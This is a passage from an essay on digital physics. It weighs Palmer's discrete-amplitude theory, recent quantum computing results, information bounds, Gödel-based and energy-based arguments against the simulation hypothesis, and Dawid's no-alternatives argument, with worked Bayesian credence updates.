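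A companion paper, *Impossible Counterfactuals, Discrete Hilbert Space and Bell's Theorem* (Palmer, 2026), explains how the theory gets around Bell's theorem. It relies on Niven's theorem, which implies that the cosine of a rational number of degrees is irrational unless the angle is a multiple of 60 or 90 degrees. The cosine of 45 degrees, for example, is 0.7071..., whose digits never settle into a repeating pattern. Bell's proof combines the results that Alice and Bob got with results they would have got at other angles. Palmer shows that the angles and cosines this requires are almost never all rational for the same pair of particles. Some of the results in the proof then have no value, so the limit on local theories doesn't follow. He works this out for Bell's original inequality and says that the version with four settings is no different in principle.

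This violates measurement independence, so critics might accuse Palmer of assuming a conspiracy. He answers that experimenters choose only an approximate setting. They can turn a crystal to 45 degrees, but they can't control the thousandth decimal place, which a passing gravitational wave could change. With L near 10¹⁰⁰, any range an experimenter can select contains a vast number of permitted exact settings. Alice and Bob can therefore freely choose their approximate settings even though their exact settings are restricted.

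Another objection is that every rational number has irrational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so a theory that depends on the difference seems implausibly fine-tuned. Palmer replies that the distance between states should be measured with a p-adic metric. In the 2-adic version, two whole numbers are close if a high power of 2 divides their difference, so 1 is closer to 1,025 than to 2. By this measure, irrational numbers are not close to rational ones. This makes the theory consistent, but nobody has independent evidence that distances between physical states follow this metric, and the extra assumption should lower the theory's prior probability.

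Whether the theory is local is also debatable. Bob's string depends on the angle between the two crystals, and therefore on Alice's setting. Palmer points out that one can rewrite the strings so that Alice's depends on the angle instead, so either person's result can stay the same when the other changes a setting. But this doesn't give one fixed set of results for all the settings, and a theory that denies such a set exists is unlikely to satisfy critics of superdeterminism.

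The estimate of L is the least secure part because it relies on gravitational collapse of the wave function, which nobody has observed. An underground experiment found none of the radiation that the simplest version of the Diósi–Penrose model predicts. Palmer replies that his theory doesn't change the Schrödinger equation, so it predicts no such radiation. He uses collapse only to set the size of L, and says it is too slow to disturb a quantum computer. In a billion years, a quantum dot with an L of 10⁷⁰ would lose less than a billionth of its bits.

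The limit depends on the logarithm of L, so an error of a factor of 10 in L changes it by only 3.3 qubits. Treating 300 electrons as one lump would lower it by about 17 qubits. But if gravity has nothing to do with L, the estimate could be wrong by a much larger factor. An L of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, for example, would put the limit at about 3,300 qubits. A supporter who switched to that value after a machine had passed 1,000 qubits would have to accept the same Occam factor as someone who keeps shrinking the cells of a grid.

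Palmer's theory is consistent with superconductors, where quantum mechanics correctly describes some 10²³ electrons. As Palmer points out, those electrons lock into one collective state, which takes few numbers to describe. Only states spread over most of the list of amplitudes can therefore test his theory. He also notes that the physicist Paul Davies had suggested a limit of about 400 qubits, because a larger entangled state has more amplitudes than the observable universe has bits. Palmer doubts that the agreement with his own estimate is a coincidence, but his estimates range from 200 to 1,000 qubits, so agreement with one of them is weak support.

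### Where the machines stand

On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) announced that it and the University of Chicago had demonstrated quantum advantage, a computation beyond the reach of leading classical methods. The computation used 70 logical qubits and took about 15 minutes. The qubits were logical only in a limited sense, because the experimenters discarded runs in which they detected errors instead of correcting the errors.

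*Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment by the team, with a changed layout and 64 qubits, plus 12 more that check for errors. Most of its operations are Clifford gates. These can entangle any number of qubits, but a classical computer can track them with a short table. This allowed the team to measure the fidelity of the state, which is 1 if it matches the ideal state perfectly. They then added 314 T gates, which make the short table insufficient, in places where the checks would still work. They kept about one run in 2,600 and collected 1,389 results in 14.5 minutes. With 95 per cent confidence, the fidelity was at least 0.349.

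Classical computers soon matched these results. The 70 qubits were in a line, which made the calculation easier to break into pieces, and another group simulated the experiment using about 159 hours of graphics-processor time. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, then imitated the 64-qubit run on eight graphics processors in 864 seconds, with a fidelity of at least 0.908, much higher than the quantum computer's. This was possible because the checks left few places for T gates early in the circuit, and late T gates add little to the computation a simulation needs.

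Qiu and colleagues also took 1,265 seconds to imitate an older 70-qubit run without T gates, for which the experimenters had estimated classical times of up to 10²⁵ seconds. The qubits were so strongly entangled that half of the output bits were fair coin flips, and the other half followed from a list of only 2³⁵ amplitudes. So 2ⁿ can greatly overestimate the work of imitating n qubits, since 2⁷⁰ is about 10²¹ and 2³⁵ is about 34 billion. The IBM team has since posted a harder 64-qubit run, with 35 T gates in its first half, that is beyond the methods of Qiu and colleagues, though its certified fidelity is only 0.162.

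These simulations weaken the claim of quantum advantage but support quantum mechanics. Martiel and colleagues note that simulating the 70-qubit run independently confirmed their estimate of its fidelity. The theory's predictions therefore held for a highly entangled state with about 10²¹ amplitudes.

Other machines have used more qubits without correcting errors. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) reports running random circuits on 78 qubits, and trapped-ion machines have run them on 98. But fidelity falls quickly as uncorrected circuits get longer. On the IBM machine, it fell by a factor of more than 100 between 20 and 40 rounds of gates.

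Progress towards the thresholds therefore depends on correcting errors. Helios, a machine with 98 trapped ions built by Quantinuum, has one of the lowest error rates. In *Helios*, Ransford, Allman and colleagues (2025) measured an average error of 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ per two-qubit gate, or about one in 1,270. *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (2026) gives the same figure within its uncertainty. In *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, Hughes (November 2026) reported a failure rate of 0.0005 per cent on Helios. According to Naru News' *What is a logical qubit*, that is the rate per round of error checks for a group of 73 physical qubits that stored information but did no calculation.

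Error-corrected quantum calculations are still small. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) describes an optimisation algorithm run on 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones. The researchers did not claim that the full calculation was fault-tolerant, which would mean that no single error could spoil it.

Even if we credit the 70-qubit run with all 2⁷⁰ operations, the graphics processor in Katz and Kotler's example could perform as many in about four days. The lowest Planck-scale threshold, 2⁵²⁵, is 10¹³⁷ times higher. Their formula also gives the largest cells that could account for a given number of qubits. For a machine of one cubic metre that runs for 15 minutes, with no outside help, it gives these values:

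| Working logical qubits | Largest possible spacing of cells |
|---|---|
| 70 | 4 millimetres |
| 171 | the width of an atom |
| 237 | the width of an atomic nucleus |
| 397 | 10⁻²⁷ metres, about the limit from gamma rays |
| 500 | the Planck length |

Present quantum computers are therefore no evidence against a Planck-scale automaton or Palmer's theory, whose lowest limit is about 200 qubits. They also don't add much to the case against automata with larger cells, because the tests of grids and Bell's theorem had already made those improbable. They do count against theories in which quantum mechanics should have failed by now. For example, they rule out the versions of Leckey's theory of spontaneous collapse in which collapse would have spoiled these states.

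They are also mild evidence against Schmidhuber's forecast, based on the speed prior, that large-scale quantum computation will not work well. Suppose someone who accepted the forecast expected a limit between 10 and 1,000 entangled qubits, and spread their credence evenly on a logarithmic scale. That person would have given a probability of about 0.58 to a limit above 70, so the likelihood ratio of the forecast to quantum mechanics without a limit is also about 0.58. The evidence is mild because most of the range is still untested.

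### If the machines stop improving

If quantum computers never reach 525 logical qubits, there will be several possible explanations. The mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that engineers will be unable to reduce noise enough for large-scale error correction. He accepts quantum mechanics, so if he is right, quantum computers could fail even in a universe with continuous amplitudes. The results from Helios count against the more pessimistic versions of this view, though storing information is easier than calculating with it.

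The computer scientist Leonid Levin doubts that quantum mechanics is accurate enough for quantum computers to factor large numbers. Factoring a large number involves amplitudes so small that the theory would seem to have to be correct to hundreds of decimal places, and no experiment has checked any physical law nearly that precisely. The usual reply is that each sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, yet nobody needs coins that are fair to 300 decimal places. Small errors in quantum gates likewise cause small errors in the results, and error correction can remove them. This reply is good if imprecise gates are the only problem, but less convincing if amplitudes themselves come in steps, as Palmer proposes.

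Suppose someone has a credence of 0.05 that nature sets a limit below 1,609 logical qubits, and that by 2050 nobody has passed that number. This failure would be certain if there were such a limit, but it might also have a probability of 0.3 without one, because the engineering is difficult and investors might give up. The odds on a limit would then rise from 1:19 to 1:5.7, and the credence to about 0.15. Katz and Kotler say that persistent failure with no apparent technical cause would be a possible sign of the limits of quantum mechanics. If such a failure had a probability of only 0.02 without a limit, and was still certain with one, the credence would rise from 0.05 to about 0.72.

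The person would then have to divide the 0.72 among different kinds of limit, not all of them digital. The pattern of failures could help. Under Palmer's theory, quantum dots should fail at about 200 qubits, photons at 300 and ions at 400, and better shielding should make no difference. Under 't Hooft's, failure depends on how hard the calculation is for a classical machine, so Clifford circuits should keep working with thousands of qubits. Failures from ordinary noise depend mainly on the number and quality of the gates.

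The design of the IBM and Chicago experiment suggests how to separate noise from a limit on computation. On that hardware, a T gate only changes the timing reference for later operations, so it adds no noise. Martiel and colleagues found that the same share of runs passed the error checks with and without T gates. They could therefore use T gates to make a calculation harder without making it noisier. If a much larger machine worked well with Clifford gates but failed whenever T gates made the calculation hard, noise would be a poor explanation for the failure. On machines that fully correct errors, T gates usually require extra operations, so experimenters would have to allow for the noise those add.

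Success would be easier to interpret than failure. Factoring a 2,048-bit number with Shor's algorithm would refute Palmer's limit of 1,000 qubits, provided that classical computers still couldn't do it. Estimates of the hardware required have fallen below a million noisy qubits, and one proposal from 2026 uses as few as 10,000 atoms. How strongly success would count against a Planck-scale automaton depends on whether its cells could imitate the algorithm through some computational shortcut. Someone who thinks there is one chance in ten that they could imitate every stage would multiply the odds of the automaton relative to quantum mechanics by 1/10. The engineering difficulty cancels out because it is the same under both hypotheses.

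A machine with 2,000 logical qubits could make a classical universe much less credible without settling whether a region of space contains a finite amount of information. Finite quantum theory would be no less credible, since its limit on qubits is far higher. Theories with discrete amplitudes could also still be correct if the steps between amplitudes were small enough.

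## Arguments from information limits, Gödel's theorems and energy

No instrument can count the states of a region of space, so physicists have tried to work out the number from theory. Others have used logic, or the energy that computing requires, to argue that no computer could produce our universe.

### How much information fits in a sphere

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit by thinking about black holes. The entropy of an object measures how many microscopic states it could be in, given what we can see of it, and under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy never falls. If someone drops a box into a black hole, the entropy of its contents disappears from view. To save the second law, Bekenstein proposed that a black hole has entropy in proportion to its surface area, which grows when the box falls in. The area grows by enough only if the box never contained more than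 a certain amount of information. For a sphere of radius R with total energy E, the limit is

bits ≤ 2π × E × R / (ħ × c × ln 2)

A kilogram of matter in a sphere with a radius of 1 metre can therefore hold at most 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits. Adding matter raises the limit until the sphere collapses into a black hole, which happens at about 113 times the mass of the Earth. The limit is then 1.7 × 10⁷⁰ bits. The holographic bound gives the same number directly from the surface area A and the Planck length l:

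bits ≤ A / (4 × l² × ln 2)

Doubling the sphere's radius multiplies this limit by four, although the volume grows by a factor of eight.

Nobody has tested either bound. Aaronson says physicists don't usually count the limit among the unknowns of quantum gravity, because it follows from applying the second law of thermodynamics to thought experiments with observers outside black holes. A commenter asked whether we can be surer of the second law near black holes than nineteenth-century physicists were of their laws of motion, which turned out to be approximations. This is a good reason to give the bounds a credence of perhaps 0.9 instead of 0.999.

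Even if each region has a limit, the total could be infinite, because an infinite universe has room for infinitely many spheres. Aaronson gets a finite total from the accelerating expansion of the universe. If the energy of empty space (the cosmological constant) never changes, galaxies more than about 20 billion light years away recede from us faster than light, and we will never receive the signals they send from now on. A sphere of that radius has a surface area of about 4.5 × 10⁵³ square metres. At his limit of 10⁶⁹ qubits per square metre, the total is roughly 10¹²² qubits. Aaronson says this upper limit may be extremely loose, but it includes undiscovered particles and the structure of space-time itself. It applies only to what one observer can interact with, and the total might not be finite if the energy of empty space faded away.

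### Finitely many answers, infinitely many states

These bounds are weaker evidence for digital physics than they may seem, because they limit only the number of states that a measurement could tell apart with certainty. A photon's polarisation has two such states, although its angle is continuous. A photon polarised at 30.001 degrees behaves differently from one at exactly 30 only about three times in ten billion when it passes through a crystal set to 30 degrees, so no measurement of a single photon can reliably distinguish the two angles. In the same way, a region with 1.7 × 10⁷⁰ qubits can have continuous amplitudes. The bounds therefore support finite quantum theory, but discrete amplitudes need a further argument.

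The bounds even count against the simplest digital universes. If Planck-sized cells held one bit each, a sphere with a radius of 1 metre would contain about 10¹⁰⁵ bits, nearly 10³⁵ times more than the bounds allow. To stay within the limit, the cells would have to be about 6 × 10⁻²⁴ metres wide, but gamma-ray observations have ruled out cubic cells wider than about 10⁻²⁷ metres. A supporter of Planck-sized cells must therefore explain why almost none of their possible patterns count as separate states. 't Hooft has suggested that an automaton could lose information, so that many patterns develop into the same one and count as a single state. This might work, but nobody has found a rule for cells that gives the right number of states.

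Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in continuum quantum mechanics, 0.3 in finite quantum theory and 0.2 in a Planck-scale automaton, and then becomes certain that the holographic bound is right. This rules out the continuum theory. If both remaining theories had predicted the bound, credence in them would rise to 0.6 and 0.4. If instead the automaton had only a one in five chance of producing a limit that grows with area, credence in it would fall to 0.12, and credence in finite quantum theory would rise to 0.88.

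### Are real numbers physical?

The physicists Nicolas Gisin and Flavio Del Santo use finite information to argue against continuous quantities in general. One premise, which Del Santo defends in *Indeterminism, causality and information* (2020), is that information always has a physical carrier. Another is that a typical real number contains infinitely many bits. In *Time Really Passes, Science Can't Deny That* (2016), Gisin points out that a single such number could contain the answers to every question anyone could ask in any human language. By Bekenstein's bound, a finite volume cannot hold infinitely many bits. Gisin and Del Santo conclude that a particle's position cannot be a real number.

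Del Santo and Gisin (2019), in *Physics without Determinism*, argue that even classical physics is then not deterministic. For example, a system's state might be a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step and loses any whole part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so after 50 steps the first digit after the point is the one that began in 51st place. If that digit had no value at the start, the starting state did not determine where the system would be after 50 steps.

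They propose that physical quantities have a few settled digits, followed by digits with only a tendency to become 0 or 1. A settled digit contains one bit of information, a digit with a tendency of 0.9 to become 1 contains about 0.53 bits, and a digit with a tendency of 0.5 contains none. A quantity with three settled digits, one digit at 0.9 and infinitely many at 0.5 therefore contains only about 3.53 bits. In *Indeterminism in Physics and Intuitionistic Mathematics* (2020), Gisin connects this idea to intuitionistic mathematics, which does not treat a continuous line as a completed collection of points.

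One reply, *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?* (2020), distinguishes a thing from its representation. The diagonal of a square with 1-metre sides is √2 metres long, a number whose digits never end, but its length is 1 if we take the diagonal as our unit. The endless digits might therefore belong to our description rather than to the square. This reply is incomplete, because changing the unit doesn't change the ratio of the diagonal to the side, and most ratios have no short description.

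A better objection is that Bekenstein's bound limits only the information someone could read out of a region, so a quantity can still have an exact value with digits that nobody can read. The bound also depends on quantum theory. Its formula divides by ħ, which would be zero if classical physics were exactly true, so there would then be no limit. Our world is quantum mechanical, and Del Santo and Gisin leave wave functions continuous when they list the quantum versions of their idea.

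They also acknowledge the unsolved problem of explaining when and why an unsettled digit takes a value. Gisin says in *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* (2018) that their version of classical physics has exactly the same predictive power as the standard one, so no experiment could favour it.

The proposal only partly supports digital physics. In it, information is finite but digits are settled by chance, whereas Fredkin's universe is deterministic. Del Santo and Gisin considered cutting off all numbers after n digits, but objected that n would be a new constant of nature and that the result would depend on the units of measurement. Palmer's theory also has such a constant, L, but it applies to probabilities and fractions of a turn, which don't depend on units.

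### Gödel's theorems and the Game of Life

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that no algorithm can capture all the truths of physics. They treat the final theory of physics as a formal system, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them. They assume that a program could list the axioms, and that the theory includes the arithmetic of whole numbers, contains no contradictions and covers all physical phenomena.

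Kurt Gödel proved that any system that meets the first three conditions leaves some true statements unprovable and cannot prove its own consistency. Alfred Tarski proved that such a system cannot define truth for its own statements. Faizal and colleagues infer that some physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole, cannot be derived by following rules. They cover these facts by adding an "external truth predicate", in effect a list of truths that no program could produce. A simulation runs on an algorithm, so it would leave these truths out. They conclude that the idea that our universe is a simulation is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

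They also cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem, which says that a theory cannot prove of any particular string that its description length exceeds a certain constant. They state it too strongly, claiming that a theory cannot decide any sentence whose description length exceeds a certain constant. If n is a random number with a million digits, the sentence "n = n" is a counterexample, because it has a very long description and a trivial proof.

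The argument depends on the step from "no theory can prove every truth about the universe" to "no algorithm can produce the universe". John Conway's Game of Life is a good test of this step. It is a cellular automaton on a square grid in which each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. A row of three live cells therefore turns upright and back again:

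```
start      step 1     step 2
. . .      . # .      . . .
# # #      . # .      # # #
. . .      . # .      . . .
```

Larger patterns can do anything a computer can. Someone could build one that checks every proof from the standard axioms of mathematics in turn and sends out a glider (a small group of cells that travels across the grid) only if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, no glider will ever appear, but by Gödel's theorem the axioms cannot prove this. Each step is still easy to compute, because it only requires counting neighbours. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) notes that, in general, running a program can detect halting but "cannot decide non-halting".

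In *Provability vs. Execution*, a published comment on the paper, Redden (2025) uses the Game of Life to make this objection. Redden separates limits on what we can prove about a system from limits on what the system can do. The paper's argument would work only if the universe had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next. A commenter in the forum thread *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025) independently used the Game of Life to object to the paper.

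Faizal and colleagues might answer that a simulation would still lack the truths on their external list. But in the Game of Life, the rule and the starting pattern already determine that no glider will appear, so a computer that runs the rule leaves nothing out, even if nobody can prove what will happen. *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument*, a supportive article in the same journal as their paper, presents the theorems as pointing towards "non-algorithmic understanding", an inference that Redden disputes.

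The argument is weakest against the universe that digital physicists usually have in mind, which is deterministic and has finitely many states. Such a universe must eventually repeat itself, so a program can find out whether it will ever reach a given state by simulating it for long enough. For example, a Game of Life on a board of 10 by 10 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰, so it must start repeating within that many steps. A theory of such a universe might still contain unprovable statements about whole numbers, but they wouldn't be about anything that happens there.

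Faizal and colleagues say that undecidable problems in physics already provide empirical support for their argument. One example is the spectral gap, the least energy needed to lift a material out of its lowest-energy state. No algorithm can decide for every possible material whether the gap is zero. But this result is about idealised materials of infinite size. For any finite block, a computer can calculate the energy levels as precisely as anyone wants. Laboratories contain only finite blocks, so no experiment has shown a physical process that solves the undecidable problem.

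They also draw on an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and by Penrose that human mathematicians can see that some statements are true even though a formal system cannot prove them. But mathematicians can do this only if they know that the system is consistent. A computer can also derive the statement from the assumption of consistency, and people are often in no better position to know whether the system is consistent.

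A computable universe that contains computers would contain just as many unprovable truths as an uncomputable one, so the likelihood ratio between the two is about 1. Gödel's theorems should therefore hardly change anyone's credence in digital physics.

### What an uncomputable process would show

Discovering a physical process that solves the halting problem would refute every hypothesis that implies the laws of physics are computable, including all forms of digital physics and, as far as anyone knows, standard quantum mechanics. Araújo wondered how anyone could distinguish such a process from randomness. True randomness also produces uncomputable records, but a computer supplied with random digits can simulate it.

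We could check the answers of a halting device, unlike random digits. In 1950, for example, it could have indicated that a program searching for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem would run for ever, which mathematicians proved only in the 1990s. No finite number of correct answers would prove that the device was uncomputable, because for any finite list of answers there is a program that prints it. But if the device kept being right about problems that no known program could solve in the time available, it would become reasonable to believe in uncomputable laws, except for someone who had given them a prior probability of zero, as the universal prior does.

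Nobody knows of a physical process that can solve problems no ordinary computer can solve, such as the halting problem. Quantum computers cannot solve it, although they may solve some other problems much faster than ordinary computers, as *The Digital and the Real Universe* (2019) explains. In principle, a particle's position could encode the answers, with each binary digit recording whether one program halts. But for a position within a metre, the 116th digit corresponds to about one Planck length, so a device could read the answers for only about 116 programs. Aaronson argues more generally that many designs for such machines seem possible but would concentrate so much energy in so small a space that they would collapse into black holes. The information bounds are therefore some evidence for computable laws, although they do not favour discrete amplitudes over continuous ones.

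### The energy needed to simulate a universe

The same bounds are the basis of an argument that we cannot be living in a simulation. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, uses Bekenstein's formula to estimate how many bits a simulator would have to store. Vazza, an astrophysicist, then multiplies this number by the least energy it takes to erase a bit, which is

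k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the computer. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the present temperature of the microwave radiation that fills space, this is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit.

| What the simulation covers | Smallest detail | Bits | Minimum energy | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | Planck length | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules | 3 × 10³⁰ times the energy in the visible universe |
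| The Earth | Planck length | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵² joules | turning more than 100,000 Suns into energy |
| The Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ joules | the Sun's output over two minutes |

Vazza bases the low-resolution case on neutrinos with energies of about 10¹⁷ eV, which can pass through the Earth. A simulation much coarser than their wavelength would not match what detectors have found. An advanced civilisation might be able to supply the energy to store this version, but it would run too slowly. Vazza sets the time step at 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, the time light takes to cross one neutrino wavelength. Even a computer made from a black hole, the fastest that physics seems to allow, would need between 1.4 million and 100 million years to simulate one second. (Vazza gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but his figure in seconds converts to 1.4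 million.) With a time step of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, close to the shortest interval anyone has measured, the same computer would need between a few minutes and a few hours.

The weakest step is assuming that a simulator needs as much information as the Earth could possibly hold. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so even ten bits for each would come to 10⁵¹ bits, 10²⁴ times less than the full-resolution figure. Vazza reports that around 10¹⁷ bits are enough for the statistical evolution of the universe's large-scale structure, though he doubts that an error-free simulation of every scale could be compressed that much. However, a classical computer that had to list the quantum amplitudes of all those atoms would need vastly more memory than he allows.

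Computers can also avoid using some of this energy, because the minimum applies only to erasing bits. Fredkin helped design logic gates that never erase anything. Vazza accepts that such computing is possible, but says that correcting errors always erases some bits.

In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) replies to Vazza that simulators would need to include only enough detail to convince the people inside, and could fill in small or distant objects when somebody looked at them. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal, and in their article *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* they also object that he tested a simulation of all physics instead of one of human experience. Vazza had argued that if many people share a consistent world and do experiments in it, the simulator soon needs a detailed model of the whole planet.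 Edge and Brown reply that he asserts this without showing it. Vazza (2026) stood by his result in an April 2026 post.

Bostrom seems to be right that simulators of our world would not have to simulate the centre of the Earth in full detail. But in his original paper he made an exception for devices that people deliberately build to exploit unobserved microscopic events and whose results they can check. A large quantum computer is such a device. If it factored a number, people could check the factors, so the simulators could not make up a plausible answer and would have to do the calculation somehow.

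Vazza's limits apply only to simulators whose physics is like ours. He generated a million imaginary universes, varying six constants, such as the strength of gravity and the speed of light, across 40 orders of magnitude. In some of them, simulating a low-resolution Earth was feasible. If the laws themselves were different, he thinks we could say nothing, as the characters in Pac-Man could not work out that the world outside their game has gravity and a third dimension. *We are probably not Sims* similarly infers that a simulating universe must differ substantially from ours in size and information content.

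None of these estimates applies if the universe is itself the computer, because it would need no outside energy supply or separate memory. *Universe creation on a computer* (McCabe, 2018) distinguishes this possibility from a program running in another universe.

In the Game of Life, for example, people have built a pattern that simulates the game itself. It uses a block of 2,048 by 2,048 cells to represent a single cell, and takes 35,328 steps to carry out one simulated step. A physicist living on a finite board could correctly calculate that no machine there could simulate the whole board at full speed, even though the board is a cellular automaton.

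## Evidence from the track record of physics and from missing alternatives

Long before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), an accelerator near Geneva, produced the Higgs particle in 2012, particle physicists were confident that some form of it existed. No experiment had detected it, but since the 1980s theorists had found no other kind of theory that fitted the data. The philosopher Richard Dawid thinks that a failure to find alternatives can be evidence for a theory. If he is right, such evidence might shift credence between theories whose distinctive predictions nobody can test yet.

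### Facts that a theory does not predict

The Higgs theory makes no predictions about what theorists will invent, so it isn't obvious how their failure to find an alternative could support it. Dardashti and Hartmann explain the connection with a medical example. Smoking causes both yellow fingers and heart disease, so yellow fingers are evidence of heart disease even though neither causes the other. Suppose 20 per cent of people smoke, half of smokers and 1 per cent of non-smokers have yellow fingers, and heart disease affects 20 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers. A random person then has a 12 per cent chance of heart disease. Someone with yellow fingers is 93 per cent likely to be a smoker, which raises the chance of heart disease to 19 per cent. If we already know whether the person smokes, yellow fingers don't change the chance of heart disease.

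The number of possible rivals to a theory affects both whether theorists find any and how likely the theory is to be right. If a problem has very few possible solutions, theorists are likely to find only one, and that one is likely to be right.

In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) gives three arguments of this kind. The no-alternatives argument applies when a long and serious search for other solutions has found none. The meta-inductive argument relies on the track record of similar theories in the same field, most of which succeeded when tested. The third applies when a theory built to solve one problem unexpectedly solves others. String theory, Dawid's main example, began as a theory of the strong nuclear force, and physicists later found that it contains gravity.

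If a theory solves problems it was not designed to solve, that is evidence that it has few rivals. When a field has ten problems and thousands of possible theories, a theory designed for one problem will probably not solve the other nine. But if only one theory is possible, it has to solve all ten.

Dawid accepts that each argument is weak alone. Theorists may have found no rivals because they weren't clever enough, and past successes matter only if the new theory resembles the old ones. A theory may also solve several problems because the problems are related. But the arguments can support each other. If theories without known rivals have usually passed their tests, a lack of cleverness is a poor explanation for finding no rivals, because theorists who kept missing the right theory would not have succeeded so often. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) applies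 the arguments to the idea that the early universe expanded extremely fast, and requires at least two of them together.

### The proof

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that a failed search raises credence in a theory under fairly weak assumptions. They use four variables:

- T is the claim that the theory is empirically adequate (right about everything observable).
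- F is the fact that scientists have found no alternative.
- Y is the number of alternatives that meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions about some future experiments.
- D is the difficulty of finding an alternative, which also depends on how clever and well equipped the scientists are.

They make five assumptions. First, once we know Y, learning F doesn't change our credence in T, just as yellow fingers don't matter once we know who smokes. Second, the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives. Third, having more alternatives does not make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty does not make it less likely. Fourth, having more rivals does not make the theory more likely to be adequate. Fifth, for at least one pair of possible values of Y, both with credence above zero, T and F are both more likely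 given the smaller value.

Let tᵢ be the probability of T if there are i alternatives, and fᵢⱼ the probability of F if there are i alternatives and the difficulty is j. The assumptions then lead to

P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = sum of P(Y=i) × P(Y=k) × P(D=j) × (tᵢ − tₖ) × (fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

where the sum covers every level of difficulty j and every pair of numbers with i smaller than k. Neither bracket can be negative, because fewer rivals never make the theory less likely to be adequate or the search less likely to fail. The last assumption makes at least one term positive. The left side is therefore above zero, and dividing it by P(F) shows that P(T given F) is greater than P(T).

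For example, suppose a theory is equally likely to have one rival or nine, and exactly one of the competing theories is right. The theory's chance of being right is 1/2 with one rival and 1/10 with nine, so credence in it starts at 0.30. Suppose also that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that theorists overlook each rival with probability 0.5 if the problem is easy and 0.9 if it is hard. They then have a 70 per cent chance of finding no rival if there is one, and a 19 per cent chance if there are nine. If they find none, credence that there is only one rival rises from 0.5 to 0.78, and credence in the theory rises from 0.30 to 0.41.

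The credence that the problem is hard also rises, from 0.5 to 0.72, a proportionally larger increase. Dawid and colleagues point out that this can happen and that it weakens the argument. The proof guarantees that credence in the theory increases, but the increase could be arbitrarily small. If theorists would have overlooked each rival with probability 0.99, credence in the theory would rise only from 0.30 to 0.31.

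The theorem still holds if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as we aren't certain that there are. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version that doesn't require difficulty to be independent of the number of alternatives. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question and can't convince an empiricist who doubts that this kind of confirmation is possible. This objection has some merit, because anyone who accepts the last assumption has already accepted that F and T both depend on the number of alternatives. But few people would deny that a thorough search is more likely to fail when there are few alternatives to find, and it is more reasonable to doubt that the search was thorough.

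### Whether digital physics qualifies

Dawid restricts his arguments to theories that make predictions, at least in principle. 't Hooft's automaton qualifies, because it implies a limit on what quantum computers can factor. Dawid calls a theory viable if it agrees with all the data anyone could collect up to, for example, a certain energy. An automaton that matched quantum mechanics in every possible experiment would be viable exactly when quantum mechanics was, so these arguments could not favour either. Dawid and colleagues count theories with identical predictions as one theory. Otherwise the number of alternatives would always be infinite, because anyone can invent endless rivals that differ only in ways nobody could observe. The no-alternatives argument therefore can't help us decide whether undetectable cells exist.

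Even the versions that make predictions don't meet the argument's main condition, which is that a theory must solve a problem and have no known rival. Nobody has written an automaton that reproduces known physics, and quantum mechanics already does so. Supporters of continuum quantum mechanics can't claim that it has no alternatives either, because Palmer's theory, which uses discrete amplitudes, is meant to fit the same data, though it predicts different results for large quantum computers.

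The failure to find a working automaton since Zuse's 1967 paper is some evidence that none exists. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Few people have worked on the problem, and most could examine only simple rules. If they had a 1 in 20 chance of finding an existing automaton, their failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.95. If hundreds of physicists had worked on it for decades and had an even chance, the ratio would be 0.5.

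How much the track record of physics supports digital physics depends on which past theories we consider similar to it, and the record itself doesn't determine which comparison is right. Matter, electric charge and light all turned out to come in units, which is encouraging for someone who thinks that space does too. But the successful theories of atoms and photons kept continuous space and continuous amplitudes. If we instead compare digital physics with attempts to find a classical mechanism beneath physical laws, the record includes both a success, the kinetic theory of heat, and a failure, mechanical models of the aether.

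The best candidate for an unexpected link is the limit on information that Bekenstein derived from black holes, since Zuse and Fredkin did not set out to explain black holes. The link would count in Dawid's sense only if a digital theory explained the limit. The simplest digital theories get the limit wrong, because the number of cells in them grows with volume instead of area. A rule for cells that produced the right limit without being designed to would be much better evidence than any of the three arguments now provides.

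### Objections to the method

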